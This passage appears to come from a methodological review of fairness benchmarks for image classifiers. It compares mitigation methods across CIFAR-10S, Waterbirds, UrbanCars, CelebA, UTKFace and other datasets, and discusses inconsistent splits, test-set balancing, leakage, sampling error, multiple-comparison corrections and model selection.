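Even after these experiments, the cause of the IBM classifier's errors is still partly a guess. In a constructed dataset, the experimenter knows the cause because everything else about the images is the same for both groups.

Researchers can also adjust a skew to find when a method starts to fail. Jung and colleagues suspected that counterfactual pairing fails on CelebA because hair length correlates with sex, but they could not weaken that correlation in the photographs. They could control the skew in CIFAR-10B, and as they raised α from 50% to 90%, the equalized odds difference grew even though pairing still made the network ignore the speckle. This is much better evidence for their explanation than the CelebA result alone.

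The third advantage is a known best answer, such as the accuracy of a network trained on CIFAR-10 without the skew.

None of this establishes that the method that works best on a constructed dataset will also work best on people.

### The same methods on objects and faces

Wang and colleagues tested whether their CIFAR-10S results carry over to people by repeating the comparison on CelebA, with 34 attributes as task labels. They measured average precision, weighted so that women and men with each attribute counted equally.

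| | CIFAR-10S, accuracy | CelebA, mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, uniform confusion | 83.8% | 71.9% |
| A label for each cell, uncorrected | 87.3% | 73.8% |
| Ordinary training | 88.5% | 74.7% |
| Reducing Bias Amplification | 88.6% | 73.6% |
| Oversampling | 89.1% | 77.6% |
| Separate classifiers, scores added | 92.0% | 76.3% |

Much of the pattern carried over from CIFAR-10S to CelebA. On both datasets, adversarial training did worst and separate classifiers beat ordinary training. But oversampling, which was nearly three points behind separate classifiers on CIFAR-10S, was 1.3 points ahead of them on CelebA. Someone who chose separate classifiers because they did best on CIFAR-10S would therefore have had the second-best method on CelebA.

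Wang and colleagues explain that oversampling works better when the two groups look alike, the skew is mild and the dataset is large. Their experiments with cropped and blurred pictures support the first condition. The network may also matter, because they used a larger one for CelebA, pretrained on other photographs. The CelebA figures, unlike the others, are not averages over five runs, so a difference of 1.3 points is not conclusive.

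The effect of skew strength carried over more clearly. Separate classifiers did better than ordinary training on 24 of the 34 attributes, including every one for which one gender made up more than 80% of the positive images. The correlation between an attribute's skew and the improvement was 0.71.

Jung and colleagues found closer agreement between CIFAR-10B and CelebA. The table gives equalized odds differences in percentage points.

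| | CIFAR-10B | CelebA, blond hair | LFW, smiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation (their own method) | 7.3 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| Fair feature distillation | 15.4 | 19.0 | 2.2 |
| Label bias correction | 17.1 | 22.6 | 3.6 |
| Reweighting | 18.9 | 24.2 | 6.9 |
| Covariance penalty | 24.1 | 34.0 | 7.0 |
| Data balancing | 25.7 | 43.0 | 6.8 |
| Ordinary training | 27.5 | 47.1 | 7.7 |
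| Counterfactual pairing | 33.2 | 51.0 | 8.7 |

The methods rank in the same order on CIFAR-10B and CelebA, and in almost the same order on LFW. However, some combinations of methods rank differently across datasets. Data balancing with pairing had the second-lowest difference of 19 training procedures on CIFAR-10B, but only the 14th-lowest on CelebA.

### Why gains on Waterbirds are easier

Some of the most impressive results in this field come from Waterbirds. For example, *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) reports that its method, combined with an older one, reduced the equal opportunity difference from 27.3 points to 1.0. Tan and colleagues doubt that such gains carry over to people. They compared 13 mitigation methods with carefully tuned ordinary training on seven datasets. The following table counts the methods whose average results beat ordinary training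 on both accuracy and fairness. For the two skin datasets, it replaces accuracy with AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive image above a random negative one.

| | Better accuracy and equalized odds | Better accuracy and smaller accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |
| CelebA | 0 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
| UTKFace | 0 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
| FairFace | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
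| FACET (everyday photographs of people) | 5 of 13 | 3 of 13 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Fitz17k (skin conditions) | 6 of 13 | 7 of 13 |

This pattern is one reason Tan and colleagues advise caution with Waterbirds. They give the same advice about coloured MNIST, and warn that relying on such datasets may make methods look more effective than they are.

The advice is sound, but the counts have other explanations too. Ordinary training left little disparity to reduce on two of the face datasets. The true and false positive rates differed between groups by an average of 2.4 points on UTKFace and 3.8 on FairFace, compared with 33.5 on Waterbirds. CelebA, at 18.1 points, had more room for improvement, but the task there was to detect wavy hair, and the labels for it are unreliable.

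The test sets differ as well. Waterbirds has a strong link between bird and background in training but none in testing, so a network that relies on the background loses accuracy, and a method that prevents this improves both accuracy and fairness. In CelebA, the link between hair and gender is much the same in the test images as in the training images, so relying on gender helps average accuracy. When Wang and colleagues weighted the CelebA test images to remove that advantage, two methods improved on ordinary training in both accuracy and fairness. The results on Fitz17k also show that joint gains are possible on pictures of people.

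### Gender traces throughout the picture

Even with a fair test set, the background in Waterbirds differs from gender because it is a single cue in a known part of the image. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues investigated where ordinary photographs contain information about gender. They removed various parts of the pictures in COCO and OpenImages, two large collections of everyday scenes, and trained networks to predict people's perceived gender from what remained. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

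| What the classifier received, in COCO | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4% |
| The person without the background | 92.7% |
| The background, with the person's outline blanked out | 79.6% |
| A list of the objects present | 75.4% |
| The person's silhouette only | 74.8% |
| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| The positions of the person's joints | 64.8% |
| A rectangle showing the person's size and place | 58.0% |
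| The average red, green and blue of the picture | 58.0% |

Three numbers describing an image's average colour were enough to predict gender better than chance, probably because many of the men were on grassy sports fields and many of the women were photographed close up. Men also tended to appear smaller and in motion. Ties and skateboards were associated with men, and handbags and hair dryers with women.

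A mitigation method that tries to hide gender therefore has to remove much of the scene. Meister and colleagues examined one that blanks out pixels associated with gender and found that 76.8% of the pixels it removed were in the background. Some of those pixels showed the objects the classifier was supposed to recognise. Converting CIFAR-10S to grayscale, by contrast, leaves every object in place.

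Meister and colleagues point out that a classifier trained for another task may not use a trace even if it is present, and that using it may not harm anyone. Face datasets such as CelebA also show much less of the scene, but the experiments with edited faces suggest that hair length and make-up play a similar role there.

### Datasets with two added cues

If gender is hard to remove because many visual cues are linked to it, results on a constructed dataset with several cues should predict results on people better than results on one with a single cue. UrbanCars allows a rough check. The task is to classify a car as an urban or a rural type, and the background and a second object each match the type 95% of the time. Sarridis and colleagues tested 12 methods on Waterbirds, UrbanCars and a version of CelebA in which blond hair has a 90% link with gender. The table shows accuracy in the worst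 cell, which does not depend on how many test images each cell has.

| | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAVias | 95.9% | 80.8% | 84.9% |
| Debian | 94.7% | 49.0% | 49.2% |
| Entangling and Disentangling | 94.7% | 47.5% | 54.6% |
| Learning from Failure | 94.4% | 46.9% | 58.6% |
| Spectral Decouple | 94.1% | 58.6% | 52.1% |
| Bias Addition | 94.0% | 84.6% | 89.0% |
| Bias Balance | 93.2% | 66.2% | 85.7% |
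| Separate classifiers | 91.6% | 86.1% | 84.9% |
| FLAC | 91.1% | 62.6% | 84.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 90.9% | 72.5% | 74.7% |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | 66.4% | 20.0% | 48.9% |
| SoftCon | 47.0% | 34.7% | 34.3% |

Four methods that reached 94% or more on Waterbirds stayed below 60% on CelebA, although CelebA's skew was weaker. Rank correlation is 1 when the methods rank in the same order on two datasets and 0 when the orders are unrelated. It is 0.22 between Waterbirds and CelebA and 0.85 between UrbanCars and CelebA.

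This fits the close agreement between CelebA and CIFAR-10B, which also has a second cue. It is still tentative because it rests on 12 methods, and because Sarridis and colleagues used a smaller network and far fewer training rounds for CelebA than for the other two. Someone who wants to try a method on constructed data before testing it on faces would do better starting with UrbanCars or CIFAR-10B than with Waterbirds.

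## Splits, group sizes and test sets

Researchers divide, trim and rebalance the same collection in different ways, so a dataset's name often doesn't identify a fixed set of images. Comparisons such as the one between Waterbirds, UrbanCars and CelebA depend on each name referring to the same images every time.

### One name, several datasets

UTKFace has no official split, so researchers make their own. In *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020), Nanda, Dooley and colleagues randomly split it into 18,966 training and 4,742 test images. Yang, Jiang and colleagues used 10,521 training, 2,220 validation and 2,221 test images when the sensitive attribute was age, and 10,744, 2,370 and 2,370 when it was race. Both versions omit more than a third of the collection. *Towards Reducing Bias in Gender Classification* (2019) set aside 474 test faces of each race and gives the total as 23,070 images, which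 may be an error for about 23,700.

CelebA has an official split. Yang, Jiang and colleagues used validation and test sets of the official sizes, but they trained on 93,141 images instead of 162,770 and do not explain why. The likely explanation is in the appendix to Hong and Yang (2021), *Unbiased Classification Through Bias-Contrastive and Bias-Balanced Learning*, which introduced one of the methods that Yang, Jiang and colleagues tested. In CelebA, women are the majority of both blond and non-blond people. Hong and Yang wanted each hair colour to go with a different gender, so they discarded part of the data. They list 74,512 training images, almost exactly 80% of 93,141. If the other three combinations of hair colour and gender are complete, the 93,141 images include exactly 2,000 non-blond women.

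| Training images | Official split | Version with 93,141 images (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 2,000 |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 66,874 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 22,880 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 1,387 |
| Share of women who are blond | 24% | 92% |

Most women in the official data are not blond, but 92% of the women in the smaller version's training set are, so a network could label most of them correctly by calling every woman blond. Ordinary training should therefore produce much larger differences between women and men on the smaller version, even though both versions are called "CelebA, blond hair".

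Hong and Yang also trimmed UTKFace. For the age task, they dropped everyone aged 11 to 19 and kept 10,531 training images, including 8,229 of men aged 20 or over but only 134 of women in that age group. For the race task, they kept 10,667. Yang, Jiang and colleagues report totals so close to these that they probably used the same procedure with a new random sample.

FairFace has 108,501 images according to its makers and 97,698 according to Bell and Sagun. The lower figure is the sum of the 86,744 training and 10,954 test images that Krishnan and colleagues used. The missing 10,803 images are about a tenth of the larger figure, so the makers may have held back one part of a three-way split.

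The names of two versions of a dataset sometimes differ only by a symbol. *HSFM* (2026) reports results on CelebA and on "CelebA\*", which has 5,000 training images in each of two cells and 100 in each of the others. *Distributionally Generative Augmentation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification* (2024) trains on a skewed subset of 20,000 CelebA images but tests on the whole official test set. To make a split reproducible, researchers should publish the list of image files in each part and the number of images in every cell.

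### Natural proportions or equal cells

A test set can keep the proportions of the collection or give every cell the same number of images. This choice can determine which of two networks looks better. The image counts in the following table come from CelebA's official test set, as given in *SAGE* (2026), and the accuracies are invented. Network A comes from ordinary training and network B from a mitigation method.

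| | Test images | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 9,767 | 95% | 92% |
| Non-blond men | 7,535 | 99% | 95% |
| Blond women | 2,480 | 90% | 88% |
| Blond men | 180 | 50% | 80% |
| Accuracy in the official proportions | | 95.5% | 92.5% |
| Average of blond and non-blond | | 92.0% | 90.4% |
| Accuracy with equal cells | | 83.5% | 88.8% |

Network A is three points better when the test set has the official proportions, but network B is five points better when the cells are equal in size. The official proportions give a model's error rate in use only if its users resemble the celebrities in CelebA. An auditor can get a better estimate by weighting each cell by its expected share of the product's real users. Equal cells are better for comparing mitigation methods, because guessing hair colour from gender then doesn't improve a network's score.

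The equalized odds difference is the same on both kinds of test set, apart from sampling error, because it compares rates within cells.

"Balanced" can also mean several things. Yang, Jiang and colleagues report a "balanced accuracy" that averages the blond and non-blond accuracies in the table. This gives the two hair colours equal weight, but not the two genders. Only 7% of the blond people are men, so network A still scores higher on this measure. *SAGE* calls the Waterbirds test set approximately group-balanced, but it has 2,255 landbirds on each background and only 642 waterbirds on each. The background therefore doesn't help predict the type of bird, but landbirds still count three and a half times as much as waterbirds towards overall accuracy.

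A balanced test set also takes a larger share of the images from smaller groups, leaving them with even fewer for training. Setting aside 474 UTKFace test faces per race removes about 5% of the White faces but 28% of those in "Others", the smallest category.

### Reweighting

Instead of discarding images to make the cells equal, a tester can keep them all and weight them:

weight of an image = number of test images / (number of cells × images in its cell)

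If the four hair-color and gender groups are weighted equally, each blond man in CelebA's test set counts 27.7 times and each non-blond woman 0.51 times. *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations* (2022) selects the same number of images from each group, while *Learning Bias-Invariant Representation by Cross-Sample Mutual Information Minimization* (2021) keeps all the images and takes a weighted average. Apart from sampling error, the two procedures estimate the same accuracy. Both papers test on CelebA's official validation images, so their results are not from the same images as results on the official test set.

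Reweighting all 19,962 images is slightly more precise than selecting 180 per cell. For network A, the 95% margin of error is 1.9 points with reweighting and 2.3 with selection. The improvement is small because the 180 blond men account for 97% of the remaining variance, and weighting them more heavily adds no information about them.

### The same person in training and test data

If a test set contains a training photograph, or another picture of a person from the training set, a network may answer from memory. This is called *leakage*, and it can hide the failures that a fairness test is meant to find. The ordinary network of Sagawa and colleagues classified at least 99.9% of the training images in CelebA's worst cell correctly, but only 41.1% of the test images. If a fifth of those test images had been copies of training images, it would have scored

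0.2 × 99.9% + 0.8 × 41.1% = 52.9%

which is nearly 12 points higher with no improvement in the network. Leakage adds much less in a cell where the network already does well on new people, so it tends to make groups look more alike than they are.

Sources disagree about whether CelebA's official split is by image or by person. *Where Flow Matching Leaks* (2026) describes it as random by image, so that the same person may appear in both training and test data. But according to *Do They All Look the Same?* (2016), CelebA's makers used the first 8,000 people for training networks, the next thousand for training a second kind of classifier and the last thousand for testing, to avoid overlap. *Logical Consistency and Greater Descriptive Power for Facial Hair Attribute Learning* (2023) reuses 3,318 people from CelebA and keeps each in their original part of the split, which makes sense only if the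 split is by person. The 2026 description is almost certainly wrong, and anyone with CelebA's identity labels can check this.

UTKFace is less safe to split randomly by image. Its labels do not include identity, so pictures of the same person may end up in both the training and test sets. Testers can look for such pairs by running a face matcher between the two sets.

CIFAR-10S can also leak between the validation and test sets. Yang, Jiang and colleagues use 2,000 validation and 18,000 test images. The total matches the number of colour and grayscale copies of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Unless they kept both copies of each picture in the same set, some test images are recoloured versions of the validation images they used to choose settings.

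### Sampling error

*SAGE* and *ExMap* (2024) both count 180 blond men in CelebA's official test set. If a network recognises 90 of them, its true positive rate is 50%, but a different sample of 180 blond men would have given a somewhat different result. The usual 95% interval for a proportion p measured on n images is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

which here is 50% ± 7.3 points. For the 2,480 blond women, a rate of 90% has a margin of only 1.2 points. The margin for the difference between two groups is the square root of the sum of the squared margins, so the 40-point difference is uncertain by 7.4 points, nearly all of it because there are so few blond men.

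This formula assumes that the images are independent, but CelebA has about twenty pictures of each person. Suppose each blond man in the test set appears in five pictures, and the network's results on two pictures of the same man have a correlation of 0.5. The 180 pictures then give the same precision as 180 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 60 independent ones, and the margin grows to 12.7 points.

Researchers can compare two networks more precisely when both are tested on the same images. Suppose a mitigation method raises the number of blond men recognised from 90 to 101. The two confidence intervals overlap, but only the images on which the networks disagree help show which is better. If the method corrected 15 answers and introduced 4 errors, chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about 2% of the time. If it corrected 40 and introduced 29, chance would do so more than 20% of the time. The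 totals are the same in both cases, so researchers should publish each network's answer for every image.

### Many small groups

The median combination of age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone in FHIBE has nine pictures. If a model classifies all nine correctly, the formula above wrongly gives a margin of zero. An exact binomial calculation shows that the model's true accuracy on that group could be as low as 66%. If the model classifies five of the nine correctly, the same calculation gives an interval from 21% to 86%.

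Small groups are especially misleading when there are many of them. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time for everyone, and each of FHIBE's 1,234 combinations has exactly nine pictures. By chance alone, about 480 combinations will score 100% and about ten will score 56% or less. A report listing the best and worst groups would show a gap of at least 44 points, even though the model is equally accurate for everyone.

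Statisticians guard against this by requiring stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, and researchers often treat a difference as real when its p-value is below 5%. With 1,234 comparisons, that rule could produce about 60 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it here to 0.004%. In the example, a group would then need at least seven wrong answers out of nine to count as worse served.

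The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k at which the p-value is no greater than 5% × k / m. Every difference up to that rank counts as significant. If the comparisons are independent, this keeps the expected share of false alarms among the significant differences at 5% or less. Suppose five groups have p-values of 0.1%, 1.2%, 2.5%, 3.5% and 30%. The Bonferroni threshold is 1% for every group, so only the first difference passes. The Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds rise from 1% to 5% in steps of 1%, so the first four pass.

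With either correction, nine pictures are too few to detect a moderate difference. It is better to name a few important groups in advance, or to set a minimum group size, as Xiang and colleagues did when they ranked only groups of at least ten people.

### Repeated training runs

Training the same network twice on the same images gives two different networks, because training starts from random parameters and uses the images in random order. A number called the *seed* determines both. Yang, Jiang and colleagues trained every method ten times. The table shows the equalized odds differences of five methods on UTKFace, in percentage points, with age as the sensitive attribute.

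| | Average of ten runs | Standard deviation between runs | 95% margin for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undersampling | 25.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Fair distillation | 26.5 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Hong and Yang's method | 26.7 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| FLAC | 26.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Fair deep feature reweighting | 26.9 | 9.1 | 6.5 |

The averages differ by at most 1.3 points, less than any of the margins, so they can't be used to rank these five methods. If each method had been run only once, almost any of them could have come first. A single run of fair deep feature reweighting could easily give a result anywhere from 9 to 45 points.

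Other differences are far too large to come from the choice of random seed. On CelebA, undersampling averaged 4.8 points with a standard deviation of 0.7, and oversampling averaged 43.8 with a standard deviation of 2.9.

*No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) calculates the margin as 1.96 × standard deviation / √(number of runs), using ten runs for most datasets and five for CelebA. With so few runs, 1.96 is too small. The correct multiplier is 2.26 for ten runs, as in the table, and 2.78 for five.

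A small spread between runs can understate how much a method's results vary. One method that changes the input pictures but not the network varied by only 0.3 points around an average of 80.6. Yang, Jiang and colleagues first searched for the best trained network to use with such methods, so this spread probably leaves out the effect of retraining the network.

Repeated training runs also do not show how much a score depends on which images happen to be in the test set. If every network is tested on the same 180 blond men, any peculiarity of those pictures can affect all the scores, however many networks are tested. Ramaswamy and colleagues estimate their margins of error by bootstrapping, which usually means drawing many new samples from the test images, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the score each time. This measures the variation due to the choice of test images but not the variation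 due to training, so a comparison of methods needs both bootstrapping and repeated runs.

### Choosing the model on validation data

Researchers usually train many candidate networks, with different settings and stopping points, and report one. If they choose it by its test score, that score is too high. Suppose 20 candidates would each recognise 50% of blond men. On 180 test images, their scores would have a standard deviation of 3.7 points, and the best would score about 57% on average if their errors were unrelated. Candidates trained on the same images make many of the same errors, so the real inflation is smaller, though not zero. Choosing the network by its score on validation images avoids the inflation.

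They also have to decide what to choose by. In this invented example, 80% of the validation images belong to the larger group.

| | Accuracy, larger group | Accuracy, smaller group | Average accuracy | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 96% | 70% | 90.8% | Highest average accuracy |
| Candidate 2 | 92% | 82% | 90.0% | Shortest distance to the ideal |
| Candidate 3 | 84% | 84% | 84.0% | Highest worst-group accuracy |

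Candidate 1 has the highest average accuracy, but candidate 2 is less than a point lower on average and 12 points more accurate for the smaller group. Candidate 3 has the highest worst-group accuracy, but although it is two points more accurate than candidate 2 for the smaller group, it is eight points less accurate for the larger.

Tan and colleagues use the distance rule to choose their ordinary network. The ideal combines the best accuracy that any candidate reached for each group, here 96% and 84%. Candidate 2 is √(4² + 2²) = 4.5 points away from it, compared with 14 for candidate 1 and 12 for candidate 3. For each mitigation method, they then look for candidates that beat this ordinary network on both groups and take the one with the smallest accuracy gap between the groups. If there are none, they accept a candidate that is more accurate than the ordinary network on the worse-served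 group but less accurate on the other.

Other studies use different rules to select a network. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) selects the one with the highest accuracy in its worst cell. Ramaswamy and colleagues select the one with the lowest loss (the error measure that training minimises) on validation data with the same proportions as the training set. Part of any difference between the studies' results could come from the selection rule.

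Bell and Sagun show that choosing a network by its average accuracy can be harmful even when the groups are equal in size. They built tasks from an easy group and a hard group, trained networks on each group separately, and trained new networks on both together. With a ResNet-18, the accuracy gap after joint training was about 1.19 times the gap between the separately trained networks. Some simpler networks narrowed the gap, but their average accuracy was poor, so anyone choosing by that measure would have rejected them.

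The ratio was highest early in training, so it depends on when training stops. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary network also did worse in its worst cell when they stopped training early.

Choosing by the worst cell also has drawbacks. CelebA's validation set has only 182 blond men, so the top candidate may have scored highest by chance. The rule also requires the sensitive attribute for every validation image, even if the mitigation method does not use it in training.

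The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set, and its backgrounds are unrelated to the kind of bird. Someone tuning a method can therefore see directly how it will do without the training set's skew, an advantage that a developer with only skewed data lacks. In CelebA, the validation set has nearly the same skew as the training set.

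## Why results from different studies cannot be compared

*The 28 Computer Vision Datasets Used in Algorithmic Fairness Research* (LaChance and Fabris, 2022) lists the image datasets that appeared in fairness studies up to May 2021. Besides CelebA and UTKFace, the 28 include sets of geometric shapes and office supplies. Only 12 contain pictures of people, excluding withdrawn datasets and their derivatives. The list comes from a review by Fabris and colleagues, who found 226 datasets of all kinds, more than 100 of which appeared in only one article.

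According to Yang, Jiang, Sun and Chen, most inventors of mitigation methods had tested them on only one or two datasets, usually of faces, and with one or two fairness measures. If two researchers each picked two of the 28 datasets at random, they would have none in common 86% of the time. Overlap is more likely in practice because CelebA is so popular, but two studies that both use it may still differ in the task, the training images, the network and the fairness measure.

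### Thirteen methods on the same data

Yang and Sun ran the first broad comparison of fairness methods for image classifiers under one protocol. They tested 13 methods on predicting blond hair in CelebA, gender in UTKFace (once with age and once with race as the sensitive attribute) and object class in CIFAR-10S. All methods used the same data splits and a ResNet-18, and they repeated each experiment ten times. They left out methods whose published results they could not reproduce, so the field as a whole may be less reliable than these 13.

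The table gives the average equalized odds difference in percentage points, where lower is fairer.

| | What the method does | CelebA | UTKFace by age | UTKFace by race | CIFAR-10S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undersampling | Drops images until the cells are equal | 4.8 | 25.6 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Fair deep feature reweighting | Retrains only the final layer | 12.7 | 26.9 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| FLAC | Removes traces of the attribute from the network's internal description | 16.0 | 26.9 | 4.1 | 12.0 |
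| Reweighting | Gives images in small cells more weight | 18.3 | 43.2 | 2.9 | 13.1 |
| Separate classifiers | Uses one final layer per group | 20.7 | 81.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Bias mimicking | Drops images so that every class has the same mix of groups | 24.7 | 31.5 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Fair distillation | Trains a second network to treat groups alike | 39.9 | 26.5 | 4.9 | 17.4 |
| Hong and Yang's method | Corrects for the skew in the training objective | 40.1 | 26.7 | 4.0 | 12.8 |
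| Oversampling | Repeats images from small cells | 43.8 | 75.5 | 6.8 | 10.8 |
| Adversarial training | Trains the network to hide the attribute | 49.5 | 86.3 | 23.4 | 28.2 |
| FAAP | Alters each picture to hide the attribute | 52.4 | 73.4 | 16.6 | 8.2 |
| FairReprogram, patch | Adds a fixed patch to every picture | 55.9 | 80.6 | 15.0 | 25.0 |
| FairReprogram, border | Adds a fixed border to every picture | 57.6 | 81.1 | 17.9 | 24.9 |

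On UTKFace, separate classifiers rank third from last when fairness is measured by age, at 81.0 points, and first when it is measured by race, at 1.6. Someone who tested them only by race would therefore recommend a method that someone who tested only by age would warn against. The training data is a likely reason for the difference. The image counts suggest that Yang and Sun trimmed UTKFace as Hong and Yang did. If so, the final layer for people aged 20 or over was trained on about 61 men for every woman.

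In these results, the sensitive attribute affects the difference between groups more than the method does. Adversarial training, the worst method when groups are defined by race, still has a smaller difference than undersampling, the best method when groups are defined by age.

The rankings still partly agree. Across the six pairs of tests, the rank correlation runs from 0.33 (UTKFace by age and CIFAR-10S) to 0.70 (CelebA and UTKFace by race). Undersampling is among the best three in every column, and adversarial training and the two versions of FairReprogram are always among the worst four. These placements are more reliable than any in the middle of the table.

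FairReprogram adds a pattern to a network's input without changing the network, which suits people who cannot retrain a model. Accuracy fell below 70% with both versions on CIFAR-10S, although they did reasonably well on other datasets, so testing only on faces would not have revealed the problem. Yang and Sun suspect that the added pattern cannot handle an artificial attribute such as missing colour. Alternatively, the patch or border may take up too much of a picture only 32 pixels wide.

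The study's results do not include ordinary training, so they show which methods did better than others but not whether any of them improved on ordinary training. Yang and Sun also mostly used the settings from each method's original paper, including the length of training. On CelebA, training with undersampling took 170 passes through the reduced training set and nearly four hours, while training with oversampling took four passes and about 40 minutes. The unequal training may explain some of the 39-point difference between their results.

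The choice of fairness measure can change which method looks fairer. On UTKFace by age, separate classifiers have a much larger equalized odds difference than bias mimicking (81.0 points against 31.5) but a much smaller equal opportunity difference (8.6 against 21.3). Yang and Sun also conclude that the choice of measure matters little, because a method that does well on one usually does well on the others, but this is too strong. The correlations behind their conclusion pool all four tests, so they partly reflect that some tests produce large differences on most measures.

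### Ordinary training with careful tuning

Tan and colleagues addressed both weaknesses in February 2026 with a benchmark called NH-Fair. They included ordinary training and tuned it as thoroughly as the other methods. They tried 100 to 200 combinations of settings for each method on each of seven datasets, which took more than 10,000 hours on Nvidia A100 processors. They then averaged the results of five runs.

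When selecting networks, they prefer those that do better than the chosen ordinary network on both groups, because they aim to reduce differences without harming anyone. If a method produces only networks that do worse on both groups, they choose the one closest to the ordinary network.

Careful ordinary training did well by this standard. On the test images, the chosen network was more accurate than the ordinary one for both groups in only 29 of 90 combinations of method and dataset. Seven of the 29 came from random augmentation, which rotates, shifts and otherwise varies the training pictures without using the sensitive attribute. The other methods improved accuracy for both groups about a quarter of the time. The selection was also unreliable. A network could be better for both groups on validation images but worse for one of them on test images, and the comparison gave the same result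 on both sets in only 49 of the 90 cases.

Tan and colleagues recommend trying augmentation before any specialised method. Augmentation raised accuracy or left it unchanged for both groups on all seven datasets, but the accuracy gap widened on five because the better-served group gained more. On CelebA, UTKFace and Waterbirds, the gap changed by less than 0.3 points. Augmentation is therefore better described as an easy way to improve a classifier for everyone than as a way to make it fairer.

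To check whether the methods' rankings could be due to chance, Tan and colleagues used a Friedman test followed by a Nemenyi test. The first ranks the methods on each dataset and asks whether their average ranks differ more than they would if all methods were equally good. The second asks which pairs of methods differ. Two average ranks must be at least this far apart:

critical difference = q × √(k(k + 1) / 6N)

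Here k is the number of methods, N is the number of datasets, and q is a constant that grows with k. With 13 methods, including ordinary training, and seven datasets, q is about 3.31 at the usual 5% significance level and the critical difference is 6.9. Ranks only run from 1 to 13, so the test can detect little besides differences between very good and very bad methods.

The Nemenyi test can miss differences between methods. For example, a method called MCDP, which penalises differences between the groups' scores during training, had better equalized odds than ordinary training on all seven datasets, but the test did not find their average ranks on that measure (2.6 and 7.5) significantly different. If all 12 methods were really equal to ordinary training, at least one would still beat it on all seven datasets about 9% of the time, so this result only suggests that MCDP is better. MCDP also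 lowered accuracy on CelebA from 86.6% to 80.3%. Still, the lack of a significant difference in this study does not mean that two methods are equally good, and selecting networks by accuracy will tend to undervalue methods designed for equalized odds.

The tuning experiments are the most useful for anyone reading older papers. Tan and colleagues trained ordinary networks with four different optimisers, the rules by which training adjusts a network's parameters. On CelebA, the accuracy gap was 6.8 points with SGD and 7.9 with Adam, a larger difference than 12 of the 13 mitigation methods made. On Waterbirds, the choice of optimiser changed the equalized odds score by up to 7.5 points. No optimiser was best everywhere, so a researcher who uses the same one for every method and dataset may favour some methods by accident. A new method can easily beat ordinary training if only the new method's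 settings were chosen carefully.

### The same method with different scores

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan had already raised several of these complaints in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (2021). They noted that some researchers use coloured MNIST with two classes and others with ten. They also found a paper that compared its CelebA results with those of an earlier method without accounting for the change from a ResNet-18 to a ResNet-50.

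One study tested seven methods and ordinary training, using the same network for all of them on each dataset and the same tuning procedure throughout. One of its three datasets tests programs that answer questions about pictures. The other two, CelebA (with blond hair as the task) and a new dataset called Biased MNIST, test image classifiers. The new Biased MNIST is more complicated than the older dataset of the same name. Each picture in it is a grid of nine squares, one of which contains the digit. Seven properties, such as the digit's colour and position and the shapes in the other squares, each match the digit 70% of the time.

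Methods ranked very differently on CelebA and Biased MNIST. Learning from Failure, which gives more weight to images that a deliberately biased network gets wrong, came last on CelebA and first on Biased MNIST. Group distributionally robust optimisation came second on CelebA, with 88.5% accuracy averaged over the cells, and last on Biased MNIST, with 27.2%, where ordinary training reached 42.0%. The rank correlation between the two datasets is −0.48. This figure is very uncertain, since it comes from eight entries and a single run on CelebA, but it does not support using one dataset as a substitute for the other. Methods that work cell by cell are at a disadvantage on Biased MNIST because its seven properties, with ten values each, can divide the images into ten million cells or more.

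Sarridis and colleagues tested three of the same methods on CelebA in their VB-Mitigator comparison of July 2025. The two experiments look about as similar as any in this field. Both use blond hair and gender as the attributes and a ResNet-18 as the model, and both report the average accuracy over the four groups those attributes define.

| | Shrestha and colleagues | Sarridis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
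| Spectral decoupling | 88.6% | 82.5% |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | 88.5% | 80.8% |
| Learning from Failure | 77.8% | 82.5% |

Learning from Failure is 11 points behind the other two methods in one study but ties for first place in the other. The studies used different training data, since Sarridis and colleagues used a version of CelebA with a 90% skew. They also tuned the methods differently. Shrestha and colleagues searched for good settings for each method, while Sarridis and colleagues took most method-specific settings from the original papers and kept the general settings the same for nearly all methods.

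This probably hurt group distributionally robust optimisation most. Shrestha and colleagues point out that the method needs strong regularisation, such as a large penalty on large parameters, to stop the network from memorising its training images. The penalty in VB-Mitigator was small, and the method's accuracy in the worst cell was 48.9%, compared with the 88.3% that its inventors, Sagawa and colleagues, had reported for CelebA. A reader who saw only the VB-Mitigator table could conclude that the method does not work.

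VB-Mitigator also omits ordinary training from its results table, and some of its averages come from runs that differed widely. On UrbanCars, group distributionally robust optimisation averaged 20.0% in the worst cell, with a standard deviation of 14.2 points over five runs. The paper's firmer finding is that methods with access to the sensitive attribute generally did better than those without it.

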